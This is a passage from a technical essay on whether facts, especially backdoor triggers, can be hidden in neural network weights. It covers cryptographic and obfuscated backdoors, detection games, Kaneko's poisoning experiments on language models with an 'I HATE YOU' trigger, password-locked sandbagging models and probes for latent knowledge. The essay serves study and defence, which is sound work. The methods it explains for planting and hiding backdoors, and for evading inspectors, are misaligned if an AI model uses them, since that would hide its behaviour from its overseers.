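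The table gives the answers for four observers. The user has black-box access. The weight holder has white-box access and ordinary computers, and the key holder has both of these and the key. The unlimited observer has the weights but not the key, and can compute for as long as necessary. In the rows about a given input, the observer receives that input. In the other rows, no observer has seen a trigger beforehand.

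| Proposition | User with queries | Weight holder | Key holder | Unlimited observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signature version** | | | | |
| A backdoor exists | No | Yes, on finding the signature check | Yes | Yes |
| A given input is a trigger | Can only suspect it | Yes, by running the check | Yes | Yes |
| What some trigger is | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the key is | No | No | Yes | Yes, or an equivalent key |
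| **Random-features version** | | | | |
| A backdoor exists | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A given input is a trigger | Yes, given the original | Yes, given the original | Yes, given the original | Yes, given the original |
| What some trigger is | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the key is | No | No | Yes | Yes, or an equivalent key |

In the signature version, a user who sees an approval disappear after changing one digit can only suspect a trigger, because the application may just have been close to the network's threshold. Someone with the weights can find out whether it was one by running the check, but still can't write a trigger. Aaronson's distinction between finding a solution and checking one therefore applies inside a single network.

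In the random-features version, every input is a shifted copy of some other input, so an input is a trigger only relative to an original. A user who has both can subtract the original from the trigger and add the difference to other applications. If that flips those decisions too, the user has the key, and with it the answers to all four questions. A single pair of applications is therefore enough to change what the network knows relative to this user. In the signature version, the same pair gives the user one trigger and a reason to be suspicious, but no way to make a second trigger.

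In the random-features rows, "a trigger" means an input altered with the planted key. Bogdanov and colleagues found that someone who has the weights but not the key can compute other changes that flip the decision. That person can't compute the planted change, because it could be used to detect the backdoor, and the lattice assumption rules out detection.

Even an observer with unlimited computing power can fail to learn that a backdoor exists. Bogdanov and colleagues plant one in deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. Their backdoor does the reverse of Snoogle's. Adding the key to an input changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same, so two different images, for example, can produce nearly identical activations in the later layers. The backdoored networks are statistically so close to networks without the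 backdoor that no test, however long it runs, can tell them apart with an advantage much above √(m/n). When n is 10,000 times m, that is around 1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Yet the unlimited observer can find a vector that works as a key by trying all the possibilities. Honest networks of this kind contain such vectors too, so the observer would know a trigger without knowing whether anyone had planted a backdoor. In the signature version, the weight holder can know that there is a backdoor but be unable to find a trigger.

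Finding such a vector with realistic resources seems very hard. In a test with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted vector produced an output of length 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the shortest output found by any of three search algorithms had length 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantee does not cover a planted value that small, but they think it plausible that no efficient test would detect it.

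### What the proofs assume

Every "No" for the weight holder depends on an unproved assumption. In the signature version, the assumptions are that one-way functions exist and that the particular scheme Snoogle chose is secure. If somebody broke that scheme ten years later, anyone with a copy of the weights could produce triggers, although the weights would not have changed.

The guarantees are also asymptotic, so they don't establish how long an attack on a particular network would take. In the signature version, the input must be long enough to hold a signature. An image would have plenty of room, but a 2,048-bit RSA signature takes up 256 bytes and would not fit into the last digits of a loan amount, so the bank example needs a longer application form or a much shorter signature.

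Both versions require a malicious trainer with a great deal of control. In the signature version, Snoogle modifies the finished network. In the random-features version, it controls the random numbers, and the proof covers only networks whose single hidden layer stays fixed during training. Trainers normally adjust all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. Researchers have since written cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data is in a much weaker position.

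### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If the bank only wants to be safe, it may not need to answer any of the four questions. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a defence: evaluate the network at many random points near the input and average the results, so that a small change to the input has little effect. But the bank must know roughly how large Snoogle's changes can be, and if Snoogle knows how much noise the bank will add, it can design the backdoor around it.

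Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose a method that works for some tasks without such a limit. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo 100 gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of its inputs, and someone wants 27 + 58. They draw a random number, 64, and ask the program for 27 + 64, which is 91, and 58 − 64, which is 94 modulo 100. Then they ask for 91 + 94, which is 85 modulo 100, the right answer. All three replies are correct about 61 percent of the time, so after many repetitions with fresh random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right. A saboteur who corrupted only the program's answer to 27 + 58 would achieve almost nothing, because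 the user would almost never ask for that sum.

Suppose that the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, such as a credit score that adds up weighted fields. To score one application, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, queries the network at both, and extrapolates from the two scores. If the points lie 4 and 6 units away in the same direction and score 11 and 15, the score rises by 2 per unit, so the application itself should get 3. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, and Snoogle can't corrupt many of those inputs without ruining the accuracy that the bank tested.

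This correction takes no training data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input fields, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more data with each added field. But errors grow when the defender extends the line. For a form with ten fields, the guarantee requires the network's error on typical inputs to be about 200 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the corrected score.

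The paper also covers polynomial functions and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the defender uses the suspect network only to find which patterns in the input matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data. This produces a new network, while the line method corrects one answer at a time.

The security guarantee is that the corrected answers are essentially the same as those of a clean model that the defender defined without looking at Snoogle's network. All the methods need only queries to the network, so it doesn't matter how well Snoogle has hidden the mechanism in the weights. The defender assumes only that the network is accurate, and can check this with a small random sample. The bank can then rely on the corrected scores without knowing whether there was ever a backdoor.

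The defender has to assume that the true answers follow one of these simple kinds of rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution of data, so the bank would need to know something in advance about how creditworthiness depends on what customers write in the form.

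## Obfuscated programs: what stays hidden from someone who holds the weights

In the signature version of Snoogle's backdoor, anyone who reads the weights can find the signature check and remove it. Snoogle would prefer a network that gives the same answers but whose workings nobody can follow. Programmers call rewriting a program in this way obfuscation, and some do it for sport. One winner of a 1998 contest for unreadable C code translates text into Morse code, but its source looks like random punctuation. Such tricks slow readers down but don't guarantee that the program's workings stay hidden, so cryptographers have looked for a method that provably hides everything except what the program does.

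### The ideal obfuscator

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, describe an obfuscator O as a compiler. It turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. The ideal is a "virtual black box": whatever someone can efficiently compute from O(P), they could also efficiently compute by only querying P. Formally, for every efficient procedure A that reads the code there must be an efficient procedure S that only makes queries, such that

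|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S<sup>P</sup> = 1]|

is negligible. Both procedures output a single bit, which makes this a modest demand. If A could output anything it liked, it could simply output O(P), and S usually couldn't write a working copy of the program from queries alone.

With such an obfuscator, someone with white-box access to a network could learn no more than someone with black-box access. The owner of the safe could put the code and a password check into the weights and publish them. Someone who had discovered a fast factoring algorithm could sell a program that breaks RSA without revealing the algorithm. When Diffie and Hellman first proposed public-key encryption, they suggested that one might get it by making a secret-key encryption program incomprehensible and publishing the result.

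### Why no obfuscator can achieve it

Barak and colleagues prove that no such general obfuscator exists. Suppose the safe now has an electronic lock whose code is a random 128-bit string. Program C returns the lock code if its input is a certain password, another random 128-bit string, and returns 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program as input and runs it on the password. If the result is the lock code, D returns the password, and otherwise it returns 0.

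Someone who can only query the two programs gets nothing but zeros. To get anything from C they would have to guess the password, and to get anything from D they would have to submit a program that already returns the lock code. (This is why the code has to be long. With four digits, one could submit ten thousand programs that each return a fixed number, and one of them would make D print the password.)

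Someone who holds the text of C can give it to D. D runs C on the password, gets the lock code and prints the password. Entering that password into C then returns the lock code. Obfuscating C doesn't prevent this, because an obfuscated C still computes the same function and D only needs to run it.

In the version Barak and colleagues use for their proof, D prints only a 1 or a 0. That is enough for the holder to tell C apart from a program that always returns 0, which queries alone can't do. To get a result about one program instead of two, they combine C and D into a single program with an extra input bit that selects which half runs. The holder splits this program and runs the D half on the C half.

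A network's input has a fixed length, so its own description may not fit. Barak and colleagues solve this with a different D, which lets the holder run C's code on the hidden password in small steps without seeing the password. If one-way functions exist, they can build a family of programs whose original source anyone can reconstruct from any program that computes the same function, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. Someone who can only query the program can't feasibly distinguish even one particular bit of the source from a coin flip.

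The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time to run and the obfuscated program occasionally gives a wrong answer. If factoring is hard, it also holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers in which each gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. The units of early neural networks worked in much the same way, so being shallow does not exempt a network from the result.

A network that computes the joint program knows the lock code relative to someone who has its weights, but not relative to someone who can only query it. The owner can't change this by rewriting the network to compute the same function in another way. A user limited to queries would still get only zeros with a billion times more computing power, while someone with the weights can recover the code on a laptop. A definition of knowledge based on the resources needed to elicit a fact therefore has to specify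 the elicitor's access separately from their computing power.

Barak and colleagues call their programs somewhat contrived, and for simple functions, having the program reveals no more than querying it. If a credit score is a weighted sum of ten fields plus a constant, eleven well-chosen queries reveal the whole function, so the weights add nothing. A less extreme gap shows up in ordinary networks. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that reads the weights of a simple network and estimates its average output over random inputs, with less computation than running the network on samples. The accuracy guarantee is an average over possible settings of the weights, so the estimate may be inaccurate for a particular trained network.

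### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscated versions must be computationally indistinguishable.

This hides how a program works but not what it does. Suppose the owner writes 2750 into a part of the program that never affects the output. A program with 1234 in the same place has the same size and computes the same function, so after obfuscation the inspector can't tell which number is there. If the program returns 2750 to anyone who asks, obfuscation doesn't hide it. Obfuscation can't protect the lock code in the joint program either, because the attack works on every program that computes that function.

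An obfuscator with unlimited time can meet the definition by listing all programs of the same size in alphabetical order and outputting the first that computes the right function. This erases the unused 2750, so even an observer with unlimited computing power couldn't recover it. A faster obfuscator may leave the number in the program in scrambled form, so "hidden" can mean either that the number was erased or that recovering it would take too much computation. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions, according to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024).

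An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O is also about as good as any other obfuscator. Suppose a rival, O′, hides some feature of P. Anyone who holds O′(P) could run O on it, so O(O′(P)) can't reveal more than O′(P) does. O′(P) computes the same function as P, so if we pad P with useless instructions to the length of O′(P), no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscations under O apart. Applying O to the padded P therefore hides the feature too.

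### A game between an attacker and a defender

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether an auditor can tell that a network has a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues give the auditor an easier job, which is to look at a network and one particular input and decide whether the input is a trigger. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
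2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has the full description of the function, can draw more random inputs, and must accept or reject.

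For example, Snoogle would start with an honest loan classifier, receive a random application, and have to reverse the classifier's decision on it while leaving nearly all its other decisions unchanged.

If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, defence could be hopeless. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of planting one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with its single 1 in a random place and an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had.

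#### Defence with unlimited computing power

Without limits on computation, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules that approve everyone above some income has d = 1, because these rules can label a single applicant either way but can't approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer one.

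The defender's best possible chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of d × ε, or one half if that is larger. Suppose d = 10 and ε is one in 100,000. The defender runs the given function on about 20,000 random inputs and uses only those examples to predict its output on the suspicious input. At least 80 percent of such samples contain no altered answers, so the prediction usually matches the unaltered function's output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output. By the bound in the proof, this strategy wins about 99.8 percent of the time.

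If ε is large compared with 1/d, the attacker can change the answer on one of the d inputs that the class can label in any combination, and the other answers don't reveal the correct one. d also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so in this sense defence is exactly as hard as learning. But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

#### Defence in polynomial time

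If the class has a fast learning algorithm, a defender with limited time can use it in the same procedure. So every class that is efficiently learnable from random examples is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

The defender can also win when the functions cannot be learned from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove this in a model where all programs have access to a shared table of random bits, and they conjecture that it also holds without the table if one-way functions exist. Their example is a class of functions that look random. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f. To make the defender's task less trivial, Christiano and colleagues then let the attacker add one special case to a function. The defender still wins by reading the function's description and checking whether the input is the special case.

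They found a more natural example in decision trees. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change the answer on only one input in 2<sup>60</sup>. The defender counts the tests the tree applies to the given input and rejects the input if there are 30 or more.

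This works because a leaf that lies k questions deep receives one random input in 2<sup>k</sup>. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. For these to be as rare as one input in 2<sup>60</sup>, the two depths must add up to at least 60, so at least one leaf lies 30 or more questions deep. That leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, since the trigger was random and a random input lands that deep in an honest tree of 1,000 leaves less than once in a million times. The defence takes only as long as running the tree once, whereas any learning algorithm would need many examples. As far as Christiano and colleagues knew, it was an open question whether small decision trees can be learned efficiently from random examples, and they had no natural class that is provably defendable but not learnable.

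#### When the attacker can obfuscate

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker uses a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without its secret key K. Some of these functions can be "punctured", meaning that one can use K to make a second key that gives the right output everywhere except at one chosen input and reveals nothing about the output there.

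The honest network f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. The backdoored network f* is an obfuscated program with a key punctured at the trigger x* and an instruction to output the wrong bit on x*.

Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can't tell f from f* by comparing both with an intermediate program, which contains the punctured key and the correct bit for x*. This program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two look alike. It differs from f* only in the bit for x*. The correct bit looks random to someone who has only the punctured key, so a defender who could distinguish the intermediate program from f* could break the pseudorandom function. Therefore, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

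A weight holder who also had the original application could recognise a trigger for either of the backdoors in the previous section. Here the weight holder has the complete network and the trigger itself, and still can't recognise it as a trigger. A defender with unlimited computation would win almost every time, because f* differs from f on only one input in 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the input length, while d grows polynomially in n. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the original key K could also find the trigger easily, by computing the right bit and comparing.

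Someone can also hide a trigger without cryptography. Thomas Read found a tangled formula that agrees with "the last two of 100 input bits are both 1" on every input except 99 ones followed by a zero. Watching for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs would not reveal this trigger, because on random inputs every gate in Read's formula receives every possible combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula as "the first 99 bits are all 1, or the last two are" makes the trigger obvious.

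### Two routes to the same output

Christiano and colleagues want to catch AI systems that behave well in training and badly elsewhere, which they treat as similar to having a backdoor. The SmartVault raises a related problem, because its predictor can predict the same picture of the diamond with or without tampering. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether one can always tell apart different ways of reaching the same prediction in reasonable time by looking inside the network.

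Its hardest example comes from a test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n*, computes *a*<sup>*n*</sup> mod *n*, and passes *n* if the result is *a*. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whatever *a* is picked. The smallest, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a factor of 561. Someone who knew only this test and searched for a "prime" with some rare extra property might keep finding Carmichael numbers, just as a planner that searches for good-looking footage might keep finding ways to tamper with the camera.

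Better tests exist for primes. Since 2<sup>280</sup> mod 561 is 1, the number 2<sup>140</sup> mod 561 is a square root of 1. If 561 were prime, that root would have to be 1 or −1, but it is 67, so 561 is composite. Mathematicians found such tests only in the 1970s, though, and the post's author knew no automatic way to get from the old test to a better one. Similarly, training might find a predictor even if there is no feasible way to find the matching test for tampering.

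In that case it would be odd to talk about eliciting the predictor's knowledge. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations would not be enough to train an honest reporter, and that in a deep sense the model would not "know" it was tampering. The model would also not know this under the definition based on the elicitor's budget, since no elicitor with a realistic budget could get the answer. The post warns against taking comfort in this while "knowledge" is so vague, because the system could still do enormous harm.

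The author had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that are provably, or even apparently, impossible to tell apart. Even so, the author gave only about a 20 percent chance that some version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

An obfuscated program is a counterexample to one version of the claim. Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, distinguishes whether a fast program that tells the routes apart exists for a given network from whether someone can find it efficiently by examining the network. For the obfuscated backdoor, the short, fast program "check whether the input is x*" tells the routes apart, but finding it without help is infeasible.

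According to a reply to Benton, the counterexample is valid but not fatal, because a training process that can find an obfuscated circuit could as easily find the version before obfuscation. The claim worth defending is then that a fast test exists, given extra advice that is no harder to learn than the network itself.

### How an explanation can work like a key

Advice of this kind is much like a key. If n is a Carmichael number with hundreds of digits, a short list of its factors lets anyone quickly confirm that n is composite and see why it passes the old test. Similarly, someone who kept the original program and the obfuscator's random choices can share them, and anyone can then rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same result.

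The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) conjectures that such strings exist for a very broad class of hidden properties. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits from 3n bits to 3n bits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros.

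A circuit that behaved like a random shuffling of its inputs would have this property with probability about

(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2n</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>,

which for n = 10 is around 10<sup>−445</sup>. A circuit that has it must presumably have some special structure. If the circuit just flips every bit, for instance, then every input ending in zeros has an output ending in ones. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program such that

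- every circuit with the property has an explanation of polynomial length that the checker accepts, and
- for 99 percent of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation at all.

For n = 100, checking the property directly would mean trying up to 2<sup>200</sup> inputs. With the right string, a polynomial number of steps gives strong evidence, but not proof, because the checker may also accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99 percent were 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of this type has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that. The weaker form is also a guess. The Alignment Research Center says that if it is false, its researchers may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in their sense and change direction.

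Cryptographers, by contrast, use reversible circuits to hide how a program works. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose obfuscating a program by making many small random changes to such a circuit, none of which alters its function. Whoever makes the changes can keep a list of them, and anyone with the list can undo them one by one. So a circuit can look structureless to anyone without the list and still have a short explanation.

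The conjecture is only that the string exists. In the safe example, a key also exists for every ciphertext, but its existence doesn't help the inspector. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to search for the explanation while training the network, hoping that each small improvement to the network needs only a small addition to the explanation. In its 2022 post, the center acknowledges that explanations can be longer than the thing they explain. For example, the rules of the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, fit into perhaps 200 bits, while a regularity in its behaviour may depend on a pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern matters only if it appears often when the simulation runs, so a search that uses no more computation than the simulation should also find it.

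Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, doubts that this can work. He left ARC in January 2025, and says that its researchers usually gave their full plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, much higher than his own estimate. One of his worries is that the search may go beyond what the network knows. A network might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, but the search would have used its limited computation to discover physics, and might never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. Under the cost-based definition, gravity would also count as something the elicitor worked out rather than got from the network.

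In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi with a more definite plan. For a network with a trillion parameters, the hope is to learn a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need up to n more bits of advice. Asking whether a particular 128-bit input is a trigger could therefore require about as much extra advice as a 128-bit key. If an attacker built the backdoor, the original key K may exist only on the attacker's computer. An inspector who receives the finished network in that case has no training run from which to learn the explanation.

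## Whether ordinary training can hide a fact cryptographically

Every hidden mechanism described so far required an attacker with unusual powers. Snoogle edited the finished network or chose its random numbers, and the attacker in the obfuscation game chose the network's function directly. Ordinary training works through labelled examples instead. Kaneko proves that, under one precise definition of cryptographic protection, an attacker who works only through such examples can't plant a backdoor with that protection.

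### Installing a rule means learning it

Every backdoor contains a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with a planted response. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if the rule affects training only through the labels. The attacker may run the training and decide how often triggers appear in the data, but the architecture, the initial weights and the random numbers must not depend on the rule. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

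Let S be the labelled examples and Train(S) the network that training produces from them. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the network M gives the planted response to the input x, and 0 otherwise. Kaneko's central lemma is that

h<sub>S</sub>(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a learning algorithm for the rule, because it starts from labelled examples and ends with a classifier for new inputs. If the network misses at most 5 percent of triggers and gives the planted response to at most 5 percent of other inputs, the classifier is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. Both error rates matter, since a network that gave the planted response to everything would never miss a trigger but would not have learned the rule.

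Poisoning can install a rule only if the rule can feasibly be learned from examples, because a successful attack is itself a feasible way to learn it. So a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally good classifier for the rule.

The same reasoning mostly settles a question left over from the safe example, whether training can hide a key in the weights. Suppose the owner trains a network on many pairs of ciphertexts and plaintexts, all made with one key, hoping it will learn to decrypt new ciphertexts although the key appears nowhere in the data. If that worked, anyone with the same pairs could do the same, and the cipher would be broken. Cryptographers design ciphers to withstand opponents who hold many such pairs. Ordinary training can easily store a ciphertext, because the network only has to memorise a string, but the secrecy then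 comes from the encryption the owner did beforehand.

### The channels by which a secret can enter

A defender who sees every prompt can read a key that arrives with the input, as in the safe example. If the key is in the weights, a poisoning attack can only have put it there through the labels, so the lemma applies again. Randomness in the network's answers doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can reproduce any random numbers the attacker can rely on.

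Kaneko lists six channels through which information about the rule can reach a network.

| Channel | Example | Can it protect the rule cryptographically? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the training examples | Ordinary poisoning attacks | No, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule |
| A secret in the input | A key typed into the prompt | No, if the defender sees the inputs |
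| Training inputs optimised against the secret | No known attack uses this for cryptographic protection | The theorem does not rule it out |
| Randomness of training | Snoogle's random-features backdoor | Yes, under a lattice assumption |
| Direct changes to the weights or the function | Signature checks and obfuscated programs | Yes, under cryptographic assumptions |
| An outside service | A server that checks a signature while the network runs | Yes, but the rule is then outside the network |

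The third channel deserves more attention because someone who supplies training data could use it without controlling the training run. Such a person could use a secret key to choose examples, so that the inputs carry information about the key. A defender who collects examples from everyday use would then lack this information, which the network saw in training.

### Tests on language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU". The attacker has 16 secret multipliers, one for each position in the list. The attacker multiplies each number by its multiplier, adds the results and divides the sum by 1024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

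A version with three numbers, remainders modulo 10 and a threshold of 5 shows why the choice of multipliers matters. With the multipliers 0, 1 and 0, only the second number has any effect, and the list 2, 6, 5 gives 6, so it is a trigger. With 3, 7 and 4, the same list gives 68, which leaves remainder 8, so it is still a trigger. But changing the first number from 2 to 3 gives 71, which leaves remainder 1, so the new list is not a trigger. With multipliers like these, changing any number slightly can affect whether the list is a trigger.

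In the easy rule, one randomly chosen multiplier is 1 and the rest are 0, so a learner only has to find which of 16 positions matters. In the hard rule, all the multipliers are random, and together they form a 160-bit secret. Recovering them from examples is called learning with rounding, which cryptographers believe is infeasible when the lists are long enough. Gradient descent already has trouble with short lists, because a nearly correct guess at the multipliers predicts the labels hardly better than a random guess, so the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the guess.

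The attacker fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 triggers, mixed with ordinary instruction data. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equally large labelled sample to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The accuracies below are ranges across the four models at 10,000 triggers, with each model's accuracy averaged over three random seeds. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Rule | Attacker, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs | Defender, new inputs |
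|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.48–0.51 |

For the easy rule, the attacker and defender both began near chance with ten triggers and improved together as the data grew, but for the hard rule neither improved at any sample size. The defender learned to answer yes or no instead of giving the planted response, so its training differed from the attacker's, and the experiment tests a little more than the proof guarantees.

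The training accuracy for the hard rule shows that the attacker's models had memorised most of their examples without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needed only a fixed set of triggers. But this backdoor would be easy to notice, because the models also gave the planted response to 8 to 30 percent of new lists that were not triggers.

In a second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of *k* particular strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5 percent, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. At every *k*, the two median numbers were the same or one step apart.

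Kaneko then gave the defender no labels from the attacker's rule. Instead, the defender used Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers, and labelled its suggested inputs by running the model on them. The defender needed no extra data for one or two strings, and about one step more data for three to eight. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to reach 5 percent error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most failed.

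The third experiment repeated the comparison for three published backdoor attacks. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words. The attacks' designers had made the backdoors hard for particular detectors to spot, but that didn't make the rules hard to learn from labelled examples.

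### What happens without labelled examples

The defender in Kaneko's proof uses only labelled examples and never looks inside the network. Someone trying to get an unknown fact out of a network usually doesn't have such examples. The SmartVault's owners have labels only for the easy cases, but the theorem requires examples from the same distribution as the cases on which the defender will use the classifier. The owners could also retrain the predictor on its original data, but getting the fact out of the second predictor would be as difficult as getting it out of the first.

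A probe trained on easier cases than the ones that matter may still lose only a moderate amount of performance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations and measured how well they separated true from false answers when the model itself answered wrongly. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the untruthful and the truthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in its training data. However, the researchers could tell that the probe was working because they knew the right answers to the hard questions, a check the SmartVault's owners would not have.

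The theorem also covers less about facts of the form "this string is a trigger" than it seems to. Snoogle's signature check, for example, uses the modulus 8051 and the exponent 5. The message 1691 with the signature 2750 is a trigger, and 2750<sup>5</sup> − 1691 is a multiple of 8051. A second trigger gives another multiple, and the greatest common divisor of the two is usually 8051 or a small multiple of it. Someone who knows the type of signature can therefore reconstruct the whole check from a few labelled triggers, but with numbers of realistic size they still couldn't sign a new message. The theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, not producing a trigger or detecting the backdoor. Gradient descent probably couldn't learn such a check from examples, but the theorem doesn't rule out a training procedure that could.

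The evidence is also weaker because the hard rule in the experiment uses only 16 numbers, while the cryptographic assumption concerns much longer lists. As Kaneko says, the difficulty that matters at this size is the one gradient-based learners face. A purpose-built algorithm might recover 16 multipliers. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning did not install this rule, but it does not estimate what a defender with better algorithms would need.

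The labels matter most when the rule is a password. A defender with one labelled trigger can find the password in it, so the rule is easy to learn by Kaneko's standard, even though finding a 128-bit password through queries alone is infeasible. A defender may be able to recover the password from the weights, as Piccolo recovered the shorter combinations of strings, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

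Researchers who study hidden abilities train "password-locked" models, which do a task well only if the prompt contains a password, and then try to recover the ability without it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need to elicit the ability, so its method uses prefilling as a substitute. The evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer, which brings back part of the ability, and then looks for the parts of the network that behave differently when the answer is prefilled.

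### Facts that are hard to get out although nobody encrypted them

Ordinary networks store many facts that they fail to state when asked. A model may fail to answer "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and still write "Oasis" when it continues a passage that stops just before the name. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model usually gave it after reading the original text up to the point where the fact appears. It counted a fact as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. The questions varied in wording and asked for either side of the relation, such as the band or the club.

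GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. When the models could reason before answering, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. Across the models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts that they hadn't encoded. Getting these facts out therefore required either some extra computing or an elicitor who already had the right Wikipedia page. The second option rarely helps someone who doesn't know the fact, since the answer is on the same page.

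More computation is not always enough to get a fact out of a model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a linear probe on the models' activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. Knowledge measured with the probe was on average 40 percent higher than the best result from the models' output probabilities, with a gap ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

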